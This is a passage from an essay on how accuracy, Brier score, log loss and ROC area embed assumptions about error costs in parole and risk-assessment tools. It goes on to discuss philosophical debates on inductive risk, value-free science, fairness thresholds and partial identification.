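Accuracy depends only on labels, so with a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.45 and 0.01 both count as "low risk". Weather forecasters have long used measures that reflect the difference between such scores. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better. For the burglar's score of 0.45, the squared difference is (1 − 0.45)² = 0.3025 if he is rearrested and 0.45² = 0.2025 if he is not.

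These numbers seem to have nothing to do with harm. But imagine a long row of parole boards, one for every threshold c between 0 and 1, each seeing the same score of 0.45. If the man is rearrested, the boards with thresholds below 0.45 were right to flag him. Those with higher thresholds missed him, and each pays 1 − c. Adding up these costs over all thresholds from 0.45 to 1 gives (1 − 0.45)² ÷ 2, or about 0.151. If he is not rearrested, the boards below 0.45 were wrong, and each pays c. Their costs add up to 0.45² ÷ 2, or about 0.101. In both cases the Brier score is exactly twice the cost averaged over all the boards. (The main text of Flores and colleagues leaves out the factor of two, but their appendix includes it. It makes no difference to which tool ranks higher.)

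Another common measure, log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the tool gave to what happened. The burglar's score has a log loss of 0.80 if he is rearrested and 0.60 if he is not. Log loss is also a total over the row of boards, but each board's loss is multiplied by 1 ÷ (c(1 − c)). This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Tool A in effect gives everyone a probability of zero, so its log loss is infinite.

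The Brier score and log loss can rank tools differently. Suppose that 1 in 100 people in a low-risk group will offend. One tool gives everybody in the group a score of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too low, and another gives everybody 1 in 20, which is five times too high. The first tool does better on the Brier score (0.0100 against 0.0115), but the second does better on log loss (0.081 against 0.092). The low score misleads only boards with thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. That is a very small part of the range of thresholds, but log loss gives it much more weight than the Brier score does.

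The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so half of its weight falls on thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75, which correspond to cost ratios between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. Log loss instead gives equal weight to equal multiples of the cost ratio, so the ratios between 1 to 1 and 1 to 10 get as much weight as those between 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. Both weightings sound impartial, but no measure can have both, so weighting thresholds equally does not make the Brier score neutral.

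Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, say that all three measures rest on pathological assumptions about the relative harm of the two errors. Accuracy puts all the weight on one ratio of harms, the Brier score weights ratios without regard to which are likely, and log loss gives unlimited weight to cases in which one error does almost no harm and nobody needs a prediction. Flores and colleagues think log loss's emphasis on extreme ratios may be desirable when one error is far worse than the other. That seems right for a tool that predicts killings, but thresholds near 0.001 are hard to justify for one that predicts missed court dates.

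### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

Studies of criminal justice tools often report the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve instead of accuracy or the Brier score. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of offenders flagged) against the false positive rate (the share of non-offenders flagged) at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen offender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-offender, with ties counted as half. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) cites a standard by which 0.70 is "adequate" for a criminal justice tool.

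The area measures only ranking. If a developer halved every score, the ranking and the area would stay the same, but every probability would be wrong. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of probabilities with the same area, 0.825, one much too cautious, one about right and one much too extreme. A judge sees a tool's uncorrected scores, whereas the area describes how well the tool would do if somebody first corrected them perfectly, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* explains.

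The area also doesn't depend on how rare the outcome is. Tool B flags 70 per cent of offenders and about 14 per cent of everyone else. If it has only two scores, high and low, its area is 0.78. Suppose 30 people in 1,000 offend instead of 100, and the tool's error rates stay the same. It then flags 21 offenders and about 140 others. The area is still 0.78, but the share of flags that are correct falls from 35 to 13 per cent.

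*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) argues that this is normal when predicting violence before trial, where 2 to 5 per cent of defendants are rearrested for a violent felony. A tool's likelihood ratio is its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, and Tool B's is about 4.8. At a base rate of 3 per cent, a tool needs a ratio of at least 32 for half its flags to be right. Published evidence puts the ratios of existing tools at about 2 to 6.

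Requiring half the flags to be right corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, which assumes that a false flag is as bad as a missed violent offence. Pollanen borrows the requirement from the civil standard of proof and presents it as an analogy rather than a rule of detention law. Someone who thinks a missed violent offence is four times as bad as a false flag would require only 20 per cent of flags to be right. The tool would then need a likelihood ratio of about 8 at a base rate of 3 per cent, and just under 5 at a base rate of 5 per cent. Some existing tools might meet this lower requirement, though it is still hard to meet where violence is rarest.

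A subtler problem concerns the weights. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated tool, the area under the curve is also an average of expected misclassification loss over thresholds taken from the tool's own scores. A tool is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies. Calibration within each group is a separate requirement, which is part of the debate about fairness. Suppose two perfectly calibrated tools score the same 1,000 people, of whom 100 offend.

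| | Higher score | Lower score | ROC area | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool C** | 0.80 for 50 people | 0.06 for 950 people | 0.69 | 0.064 |
| **Tool D** | 0.19 for 500 people | 0.01 for 500 people | 0.75 | 0.082 |

Tool D has the larger area, but Tool C has the better Brier score. In Tool C's area, 95 per cent of the weight falls on a threshold of 0.06, at which a missed offence is about 15 times as bad as a false flag. In Tool D's area, half the weight falls on a threshold of 0.01, at which a missed offence is 99 times as bad, and half on 0.19, at which it is about 4 times as bad. Comparing the areas therefore means judging the tools by different assumptions about how bad each error is, which nobody chose. Hand objected that this makes the badness of each error depend on the model.

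The area under the curve has a respectable defence. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) derives it as the expected loss of someone who decides what share of people to flag and lets that determine the threshold. A probation office does this when it fills places on a treatment programme from the top of a ranked list. If it doesn't yet know how many places there will be, the quality of the whole ranking matters. Here the area has an advantage over the other measures. Schneider and colleagues prove that accuracy, the Brier score and log loss do not reliably rank models for choosing the top few cases from a list. A parole board that decides each case on its merits has no quota to fill, so it has less reason to care about the area.

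### Which measures researchers use

Flores and colleagues also surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, a large general conference on machine learning; FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency; and CHIL, on health. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to record which measures the papers reported for binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. The table gives the share of these papers that used each measure.

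| | Accuracy | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| **ICML** | 55.8% | under 25% |
| **FAccT** | 61.3% | under 25% |
| **CHIL** | 33.6% | 78.8% |

Fewer than 15 per cent of the papers used the Brier score or log loss to evaluate a classifier, although developers routinely train models with log loss. A stronger language model confirmed the pattern, but the researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

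Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly use measures that do not fit the decisions their models are for. They argue that in most real uses, each case is decided separately and nobody knows the exact threshold in advance, so the Brier score and log loss are more suitable. The criticism is a little harsh on ICML, where many papers test a general method on standard data and no one will be detained or treated as a result. It applies more strongly to FAccT, because specialists in fairness have more reason than most to ask whether the two kinds of error are equally bad, yet they used accuracy most of all.

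### Do equal costs need a defence?

Philosophers have disagreed over whether plain accuracy involves any value judgement. Their dispute concerns loss functions, the formulas that set the penalty for each wrong answer during training. A learning algorithm searches for the model with the smallest total penalty.

Karaca takes an argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953 about accepting hypotheses and extends it to model-building. His example is a bank that wants to sort loan applicants into low and high risk. The bank can wrongly reject a good customer or wrongly accept a bad one. A bank that values growth will penalise the first error more heavily, and one that values security will penalise the second. The same records will produce a different model for each bank, and they can't show which bank has the better priorities. Karaca calls training with unequal penalties "cost-sensitive"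 and says it requires social values. He calls training with equal penalties "cost-insensitive", and on his account it simply minimises the share of errors and so maximises predictive accuracy.

Sterkenburg replies that equal penalties are also a choice, and that the evidence doesn't require it. Many learning algorithms can't use a plain count of errors, because they improve a model in small steps and the count doesn't change smoothly. Engineers substitute something more convenient, such as squared error. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with moral and social values. His reply therefore shows that people choose a loss function partly for reasons other than truth, but not that those reasons are moral.

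The accuracy identity supports Sterkenburg, since "cost-insensitive" training is cost-sensitive training with c set to 0.5. But a researcher can measure how often a tool is right without any opinion about how harmful its errors are, just as a teacher can mark a spelling test without thinking that every misspelling does equal damage. The assumption that both kinds of error are equally bad comes in only when someone uses the result as a reason to choose one tool over another for parole.

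Karaca is more convincing when he says that measuring a model's fit to test data is purely epistemic. Tool B's 84 per cent accuracy on those 1,000 people does not depend on anyone's views about prison. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists conditions that are sufficient for extending such a result to new people: the test data must be independent of the model, randomly sampled from the same population, and large enough. Whether these conditions hold is a factual matter. An agency that tests a tool on people released ten years ago, for example, may well not have a random sample of the population it now assesses.

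Karaca also says that the reasons for choosing a suitable measure are purely epistemic, which is harder to accept. When positives are rare, he recommends the F1 score, which combines the share of offenders whom the tool flags with the share of flags that are correct. On this measure Tool A scores 0 and Tool B scores 0.47. But the F1 score doesn't count correctly cleared people, and a defendant who wants the court to leave harmless people alone might reasonably object to that.

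### Honest probabilities and their limits

The strongest defence of accuracy as an epistemic aim gives up counting labels and appeals to honest probabilities. Suppose the burglar's true probability of rearrest is p and the tool reports s. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when s equals p. If p is 0.45, reporting 0.45 gives an expected score of 0.2475, and exaggerating to 0.60 gives 0.27. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and log loss is another example. An error count does not reward precision in this way, because any report below 0.5 produces the same label.

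Reporting the true probability is best however bad each kind of mistake is, because each parole board does best, on average, by applying its own threshold to that probability. A false report can't help any board and may mislead some, so it can't be better under any weighting of the boards. According to *Learning Against Nature* (2026), Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that any proper scoring rule amounts to the expected benefit from a portfolio of future yes-or-no decisions, for someone who does not know which one will come up. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) adds the converse, that every weighted mixture of such decisions yields a proper score.

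A useful tool must be calibrated, but it must also separate people by risk. In the original example, a score of 0.10 for all 1,000 people would be calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish those at higher risk from those at lower risk. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes how the expected value of a proper score splits into two corresponding parts, one for calibration error and one for the uncertainty about outcomes that would remain even after perfect recalibration.

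A defender of the value-free ideal can argue that if Tool B reports probabilities instead of labels, it is at least as good as Tool A for everyone, whatever they think about crime and punishment. Suppose Tool B reports 0.35 for the 200 people and 0.0375 for the other 800, of whom 30 offend, while Tool A reports 0 for everyone. A board with a threshold above 0.35 flags nobody under either tool, so the tools are equally good. A board with a lower threshold does less harm with Tool B. At a threshold of 0.5, Tool B's accuracy is also 90 per cent. It was 84 per cent earlier because somebody had decided to flag people with a probability of 0.35.

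This kind of superiority is not rare. Suppose one calibrated tool divides people into groups, and another calibrated tool divides those groups more finely. Anyone with the finer scores could work out the coarser ones, so having the finer scores can't make their decisions worse. Useful extra information, with enough data to learn from it, therefore makes a tool better, or at least no worse, at every threshold. An engineer can pursue it without an opinion on how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

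Neither Tool C nor Tool D is a finer version of the other. Tool C picks out a few very dangerous people, while Tool D picks out many who are almost certainly safe. Both are calibrated. Tool C does less harm if a missed offence is less than about 7.2 times as bad as a false flag, and Tool D does less harm if it is between about 7.2 and 99 times as bad. Above 99 times, both tools flag everybody. Their ROC curves cross, which *Forks Over Knives* says is common when comparing several classifiers.

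The defender could tell the engineer to combine the two tools, since the combination would be at least as good as either at every threshold. This is good advice when there are enough data. But real models are trained on limited records and have some error, and reducing the error at one threshold may increase it at another. As Schneider and colleagues point out, nobody observes the true probabilities, so nobody can check that a model has reached the minimum of a proper score. All proper scoring rules rank a perfect model first, but they can rank two imperfect models differently.

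Flores and colleagues found such a reversal in data on breast cancer. Doctors may prescribe tamoxifen to prevent the disease if a woman's risk is high enough, but guidelines and researchers have set the threshold at different levels: 1.66, 2 and 3 per cent. The team compared four models, one of which they had adjusted during training to do well around 2 per cent. Over all thresholds, the adjusted model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66 and 3 per cent it was the best, with an average log loss of 0.0123 against 0.0153. One of the other models had the largest ROC area. A hospital that chose by the overall Brier score would have rejected the model that was most useful for deciding whether to prescribe tamoxifen.

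They propose averaging the cost only over the thresholds that experts consider plausible. Experts then don't have to agree on an exact cost ratio, but the range still has to come from people who have thought about cancer and the side effects of treatment. Training a model for the right range is harder than evaluating it over that range. In *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, Sharma (2026) derives a loss function for a tool whose users have different error costs. This loss function has a better worst-case guarantee than two simpler choices, but the models trained with it were not consistently better in simulations.

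People who disagree about how much worse one kind of error is than the other can still agree about which tool is better. The ratios in the first table run from Blackstone's 10 to 1 to the anxious agency's 1 to 4, which probably covers most people's views about detention. People in that range would disagree about whom to detain, but they should all prefer Tool C to Tool D or be indifferent between them, even though Tool D has the larger ROC area.

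## Can a tool report probabilities and leave the values to the decision-maker?

Parole boards that disagree about which errors are worse can all use an honest estimate of probability. This suggests a division of labour in which the tool estimates how likely the burglar is to be rearrested and the board decides what to do about it. According to the separation view, estimating a probability requires no value judgements, and they enter only when someone acts on the estimate. Philosophers argued over a similar division between scientists and the public in the 1950s, and much of the dispute about risk tools repeats their arguments.

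### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s tried to protect science from cultural prejudice by distinguishing the discovery of a hypothesis from its justification, as Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Values might influence which ideas occurred to a scientist, but only reason and evidence could justify them. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that justification needs values too:

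1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

We want much better evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the problem in those terms. His claim was about what it takes to justify accepting a hypothesis, and he left the question of how scientists think to psychologists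 and sociologists.

Researchers may seem to avoid the judgement by following a convention, such as testing hypotheses at the 5 per cent significance level. Rudner replied that this figure has no firm theoretical basis, so someone still has to judge that it is strict enough for the case. (He also misdescribed it, as meaning that one accepted result in 20 is wrong. It means that when there is no real effect, the test will wrongly report one 1 time in 20.)

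Heather Douglas, whose work in 2000 gave the argument from inductive risk its current form, extended it to choices made earlier in research. Karaca quotes her as saying that accepting "methodologies, data, and interpretations" also carries inductive risk. Suppose a developer finds two arrest records with the same name and almost the same date of birth. If she merges them and they belong to different men, one man's score will rise because of another man's arrests. If she keeps them apart and they belong to the same man, his score will be too low. She has to decide how closely records must match to be merged long before the tool gives anyone a score.

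### One number for many decisions

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first step, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should only work out how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence and let other people act on that probability.

His example, which Karaca retells, is a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor has to decide whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a monkey. A 0.999 probability that the vaccine is safe may be high enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declared it safe or unsafe would serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can make a sensible decision. A doctor who uses the vaccine needn't accept that it is safe, just as someone who takes an umbrella needn't accept that it will rain.

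Jeffrey's reply suits machine learning well. Johnson imagines an image-recognition program that detects people. She suggests that 75 per cent accuracy would be acceptable for switching on office lights, but that a self-driving car must be almost perfectly accurate, so engineers can't decide how much error to tolerate without considering ethics. Jeffrey could answer that the program should report a probability. If a shape has a 0.2 probability of being a person, the lights can stay off, but the car should brake.

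Similarly, the burglar's probability of 0.45 might go both to a parole board and to a charity that offers job training. The board may need a high probability before it keeps him in prison, while the charity may offer him a place at only 0.1, since an unnecessary course does little harm. The manual for COMPAS divides case management into assessment, interpretation, planning, implementation and evaluation. Johnson observes that a defender of value-free tools can say that COMPAS does only the assessment, and that practitioners carry out the other four steps and make the value judgments in them.

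### Is a probability a hypothesis too?

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that anyone who determines that a probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, and his critics had already conceded that accepting a hypothesis requires values. Jeffrey's defenders answer that assigning a probability doesn't involve accepting any hypothesis. Someone can be 45 per cent confident of rain without also accepting the hypothesis that the probability of rain is 45 per cent.

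That answer works for a personal degree of confidence, but a parole tool's score is a claim about the world. If 60 in 100 people with records like the burglar's will be rearrested, a score of 0.45 is wrong, and people may suffer as a result. Rudner is right about that, but it doesn't follow that the developer must weigh the suffering to choose the number.

Suppose she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 35 or 55 in 100, so she expects an average of 45 rearrests per 100 such men. If every error of the same kind does the same harm, the expected harm of each decision depends only on that average. A board with a threshold of 0.4 should therefore flag the man whether or not it knows about her doubts. If she reported 0.55 to be on the safe side, she would mislead a board with a threshold of 0.5 into flagging him. Her doubts would matter to a board that could postpone its decision and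 get better evidence, but she can report them without deciding how bad a mistake would be.

Brown calls Rudner's rejoinder the start of a "downstream regress", in which the probability is uncertain, the probability of that probability is uncertain too, and so on without reaching certainty. But the averaging argument doesn't need certainty. It is also a better defence than the one in Henschen's *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (2021). On Brown's account, Henschen says that scientists in practice don't consider these higher-order uncertainties. But as Brown replies, scientists in practice don't leave every decision to others either.

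A harder problem arises when reasonable methods give different probabilities, such as 0.35 and 0.55. To average them, the developer must know how much weight to give each, and there may be no evidence about that.

Brown also describes an "upstream regress" involving choices like the one about the two arrest records. The developer could handle that choice by estimating the probability of a match and allowing for it in the score. Brown thinks that real research involves too many such choices, and that they are too complex, for anyone to pass them all on to the decision-maker this way. He adds that a final probability can combine the uncertainties but not their consequences. For example, a wrongly merged record might keep a man in prison and also lose him a job years later if an employer buys the file.

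Philosophers have studied these choices closely in climate science and still disagree about how much the choices affect the final probability. As Karaca reports, Eric Winsberg argues that a climate modeller's choice between methods inevitably reflects a value judgement about which errors to risk, while Wendy Parker thinks he exaggerates how much social values influence estimates of uncertainty.

### A valid argument from responsibility

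Douglas's version of the argument doesn't depend on whether assigning a probability counts as accepting a hypothesis. Brown and Stegenga, in *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, repaired a reconstruction of it by the philosopher Joyce Havstad. Her reconstruction showed that it is false that scientists ought *not* to consider the consequences of error, and invalidly concluded that they ought to. Similarly, it is false that Nancy ought not to go free-diving in the Maldives, but it doesn't follow that she ought to go.

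The repaired argument is that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, so they ought to consider the predictable consequences of error. If they had no such duty, they would not be responsible for their actions as scientists, and their moral responsibilities would differ from everyone else's. Where this duty requires them to consider non-epistemic consequences, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role inside scientific inference. The argument applies only when scientists can foresee such consequences, as they plainly can in risk assessment.

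The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so a supporter of the separation view should question the last premise, which assumes that the weighing has to happen inside the inference. A conscientious developer could test her tool on recent cases, explain its limits and refuse to sell it to an agency that would misuse it. She would be taking responsibility for the consequences of error without changing the burglar's score of 0.45. The two authors disagree about what the argument achieves. Stegenga defends a version of the value-free ideal that he considers immune to it, while Brown thinks that no version is tenable.

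Brown replies to developers who want to leave the weighing to others that scientists can always make their advice safer by making it vaguer, but vague advice is of little use to the people who need it. How vague it should be depends on what they need it for, which is a non-epistemic matter. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks that critics were right about Rudner's argument as he stated it, but that his rejoinder can be completed by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A developer may privately have an exact degree of confidence without having decided anything, but she has to decide what to print on the score sheet.

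Risk analysts have had much the same debate. Brian MacGillivray defended value-free risk assessment, partly by criticising significance tests. In *Comment* (2020), Hicks and two colleagues accept that his criticisms defeat some formulations of the argument from inductive risk, but argue that the concerns behind it remain. The arrest-records example supports their reply because it involves no significance test.

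### Keep the predictor, change the thresholds

The most precise argument for the separation view comes from economists. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) consider a planner who wants good outcomes but also cares about equity between groups. They argue that this concern should change only how the planner uses the predictions, for example by setting a different threshold for each group, and not the prediction function itself.

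Their example is college admissions, but the reasoning also works for parole. Suppose a board has to release a fixed number of prisoners. It wants few rearrests, and it also cares how many of the people it releases come from a disadvantaged group, B. The value of a list of people to release is then

value = E(number released from B) − k × (sum of the rearrest probabilities of everyone released),

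where E measures how much the board values releasing a given number from B, and k measures how bad it thinks a rearrest is.

If two lists have the same number of people from B, the first term is the same for both, so the better list is the one with the lower total risk. If a list includes one member of a group but leaves out a safer member of the same group, swapping them improves the list. The best list therefore contains the safest people in each group, whatever the board thinks about equity. Its views on equity determine only how many people come from each group, and so each group's threshold.

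In a hypothetical case, the board will release four of eight prisoners. The four prisoners in group A have rearrest probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the four in group B have probabilities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55.

| Policy | Released from A | Released from B | Expected rearrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four lowest risks** | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| **Two from each group** | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.90 |
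| **Two from each group, worse predictor** | 0.10, 0.20 | any two | 1.10 on average |

Releasing two from each group adds 0.05 expected rearrests, and the board can decide whether to accept that increase. In the last row, the developer has tried to help group B by removing an item, such as work history, on which its members tend to do badly. The tool now gives all four members their average probability, 0.40, so the board has to pick two at random. Group B gains nothing, expected rearrests rise, and the man with a probability of 0.25 may stay in prison while the man with 0.55 is released.

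The same reasoning counts against hiding race from a tool. A tool that uses one set of weights for everyone may rank the members of one group inaccurately if, say, test scores predict grades differently for them. Kleinberg and colleagues found in their college data that including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes, in the simplest case, that the planner fully controls both the algorithm's design and its use. Real developers rarely have that much control. A judge may ignore the thresholds, or the law may forbid different ones for different races. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. If a planner can't set separate thresholds, altering the predictor may be the only way left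 to change who benefits, and the proof doesn't show that doing so would be a mistake.

The proof also assumes that the board has the right probabilities. With limited data, one model may be more accurate for group A and another for group B, so a board that cares about equity might have a reason to prefer the second model. The developer can avoid this conflict by using each model for the group it suits if the tool is allowed to use group membership. Otherwise, someone has to choose between the models.

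The choice of target outcome is a bigger problem, because the board has to make it before the proof can begin. If the tool uses arrests as a proxy for offences, the best predictor of arrest may be a poor predictor of offending, which is what the board cares about, as in the earlier example of the heavily policed neighbourhood. A board that wanted to be fair would then have a good reason to change the predictor, but only because the tool was predicting arrests instead of offences.

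Rambachan and colleagues present their later results as a baseline set of assumptions that anyone who wants a different conclusion has to change, and this result is best read the same way. It refutes the common idea that a fair tool must be a deliberately worse predictor, but it doesn't show that a developer can choose what to predict, or which imperfect model to use, without value judgements.

### When the tool prints a label

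The separation view also depends on tools reporting probabilities, and many don't. COMPAS gives each defendant one of ten score levels, and groups the levels into low, medium and high. Each level corresponds to a tenth of a comparison group, so a score of 7 shows where a person ranks in that group but not the probability that he will be rearrested.

Labels can prevent a board from acting on its own values. Suppose a tool prints "medium" for every probability of rearrest from 0.2 to 0.5. Of the 300 people with this label, 200 have a probability of 0.25 and 100 have a probability of 0.45. A board with a threshold of 0.4 would like to flag only the 100, but it can't tell which people they are. It flags nobody, because the average for the whole group is about 0.32. A threshold of 0.4 means the board thinks a missed rearrest is 1.5 times as bad as a false flag. If a false flag counts as one unit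 of harm, flagging the 100 would have produced 55 false flags, or 55 units, while not flagging them produces 45 missed rearrests, or 67.5 units. A board with a threshold of 0.3 would flag all 300 people, including the 200 it would have cleared if it had seen their probabilities.

Whoever drew the lines at 0.2 and 0.5 therefore made a choice about error costs for every board. By the threshold rule, these lines correspond to cost ratios of 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. A developer might reasonably defend three labels as easier to understand than a decimal, but that doesn't explain why the lines should be where they are. The tool could print the probability next to the label, or the agency could draw the lines itself. Either would return the choice to the decision-maker, as the separation view requires.

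Johnson gives two answers to the proposal that the value-free ideal should apply only to updating probabilities on fixed evidence. One is that most machine-learning programs do more than assign probabilities. They classify people and automate decisions, so anyone who falls back on this restricted ideal has to admit that most programs now in use fall outside it.

This is a fair criticism of companies that advertise a classifier as objective. It does less to answer Johnson's question of whether a value-free tool is possible in principle. If a tool that reports only probabilities can be value-free, then a value-free tool is possible, even if few agencies buy one.

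Johnson's case in principle therefore depends on her other answer, that the restricted ideal addresses only the argument from inductive risk. Some feminist philosophers of science also argue that nobody can draw a clear line between epistemic and non-epistemic values. If they are right, the methods that produce a probability may depend on social values, even if the tool reports only that probability. Critics of Jeffrey often say that human scientists are nothing like ideal calculators of probability, but Johnson concedes that machine-learning programs might come closer.

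### Reporting a range

The economist Charles Manski offers a way to keep science and values apart when the data don't settle a probability. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he argues that Rudner and his successors needlessly assumed that scientists must either accept or reject a hypothesis. Researchers can instead report every probability consistent with the data and with assumptions they can defend, an approach econometricians call partial identification.

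The problem arises constantly with parole tools, because nobody can observe what a prisoner who was kept in prison would have done if released. Suppose that, of 1,000 prisoners with records like the burglar's, boards released 800 and kept 200 in prison. Of those released, 360 were rearrested, a rate of 0.45. A developer who ignores the other 200 will report that rate. But if none of the 200 would have been rearrested, the rate for all 1,000 is 0.36, and if all of them would have been, it is 0.56. The range is as wide as the share of missing outcomes, 0.2. Collecting 100,000 records instead of 1,000 wouldn't narrow it if boards still kept a fifth of the prisoners.

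| Assumption about the 200 who stayed in prison | Probability of rearrest for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **Same rearrest rate as the others** | 0.45 |
| **At least as high a rate as the others** | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| **None** | 0.36 to 0.56 |

Researchers often assume, as in the first row, that data are missing at random, because this gives them a single number. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is doubtful here because boards try to keep the more dangerous prisoners in prison. He calls reporting exact figures on such weak grounds "incredible certitude".

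Better assumptions can narrow a range without reducing it to a point. In one of Manski's examples, three doctors' records imply that their patients' chance of survival is 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1, respectively. If we can credibly assume that the three groups of patients have the same chance, that chance must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. A developer could narrow a range in the same way by comparing parole boards of differing strictness, provided that cases were assigned to the boards at random.

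A range is enough for many decisions. With no assumptions, the burglar's range is 0.36 to 0.56, so a board with a threshold of 0.3 should flag him and a board with a threshold of 0.6 should not. A board with a threshold of 0.4 needs another rule. Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst shortfall from the best decision is smallest. If the losses from the two errors add up to 1, flagging the burglar is worse than clearing him by at most 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.04, while clearing him is worse than flagging him by at most 0.56 − 0.4 = 0.16, so the board should flag him. With only two options, the rule is equivalent to comparing the threshold with the middle of the range, 0.46.

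Manski also considers planners who can treat similar people differently. Under minimax regret, such a planner would use a mixture of the two options, so the board here would flag 80 out of every 100 such men and clear the other 20. This hedges against both errors, and may be sensible when a health service is choosing between two treatments. It is harder to accept when the choice is between prison and freedom, because the board would have no better reason for releasing one man than another. A board can't determine from the data whether to use such a rule.

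Manski holds that society decides what counts as a good outcome and researchers decide which possibilities remain open. But he admits that credibility is subjective and that he has no general definition of it. A developer who rules out a possibility as incredible may be wrong, and Rudner would ask how sure she had to be before ruling it out. She can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the board the whole table, to show what each assumption adds. This is practical when there is one gap in the records, but much less practical when the developer has also had to match names, clean data and choose a model, with several defensible options at each step.

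## Does learning from data itself require value judgements?

Even with clean records and an agreed target outcome, a developer has to get from the people in the records to people who aren't in them. Suppose she has the records of six people who left prison some years ago. (Real tools need far more, but six are enough to show the difficulty.)

| Age at release | Earlier arrests | Rearrest within two years |
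|---|---|---|
| **19** | 4 | Yes |
| **22** | 3 | Yes |
| **23** | 5 | Yes |
| **31** | 1 | No |
| **38** | 0 | No |
| **45** | 2 | No |

One rule that fits all six records predicts a rearrest for anyone under 25. Another predicts one for anyone with three or more earlier arrests. The burglar is 24 and has two earlier arrests, so the first rule predicts that the police will arrest him again and the second predicts that they won't. The six records give no reason to prefer either rule.

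A seventh record could break this tie if it came from a young person with few arrests or an older one with many. But countless other rules would still fit the data. One rule could predict rearrest for anyone under 25 except people born on 29 February. Another could predict it only for the three people in the table who were rearrested. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that finite data are compatible with more than one general conclusion.

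A learning algorithm can choose a rule because its designer has limited the options or ranked them in advance. An algorithm that considers only age limits will find the first rule, and one that considers only numbers of arrests will find the second. Computer scientists call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. The term is neutral, since an algorithm without one could store the six records but predict nothing about a seventh person. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues against the contrary belief, that machine learning can draw conclusions from data without any theory, and calls it a "theory-free ideal".

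The dispute is over whether an inductive bias has to involve moral or political values. Sterkenburg quotes a 2023 textbook on deep learning, according to which inductive inference makes models "deeply value-laden".

### Can we sort the assumptions into two kinds?

Johnson starts from a picture of objectivity that the philosopher Louise Antony named after *Dragnet*, a television series about a policeman who wants "just the facts". A scientist who had only the facts would have six records but couldn't draw a conclusion from them. Johnson calls the assumptions needed to draw one "canons of inference". The most famous is that the future will resemble the past, but it doesn't help much because the future could resemble the past in many ways. The age rule and the arrests rule both assume it, and they give opposite predictions for the burglar.

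Engineers therefore need more specific canons, and under the value-free ideal they may use only epistemic ones, such as Kuhn's accuracy and simplicity. Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic canons from non-epistemic ones. She takes the argument from the feminist philosopher of science Helen Longino and distinguishes two versions of it.

One version of the argument concerns how we justify choosing some virtues over others. Kuhn wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted ones. Longino proposed the opposing virtue of novelty, which favours theories that differ from accepted ones. Someone who thinks accepted theories have helped to subordinate women has a political reason to want novelty. On Longino's view, someone who prefers consistency is also taking a political side, knowingly or not, because consistency protects those theories. If the choice depends on politics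 either way, calling one of the virtues "epistemic" doesn't make it value-free.

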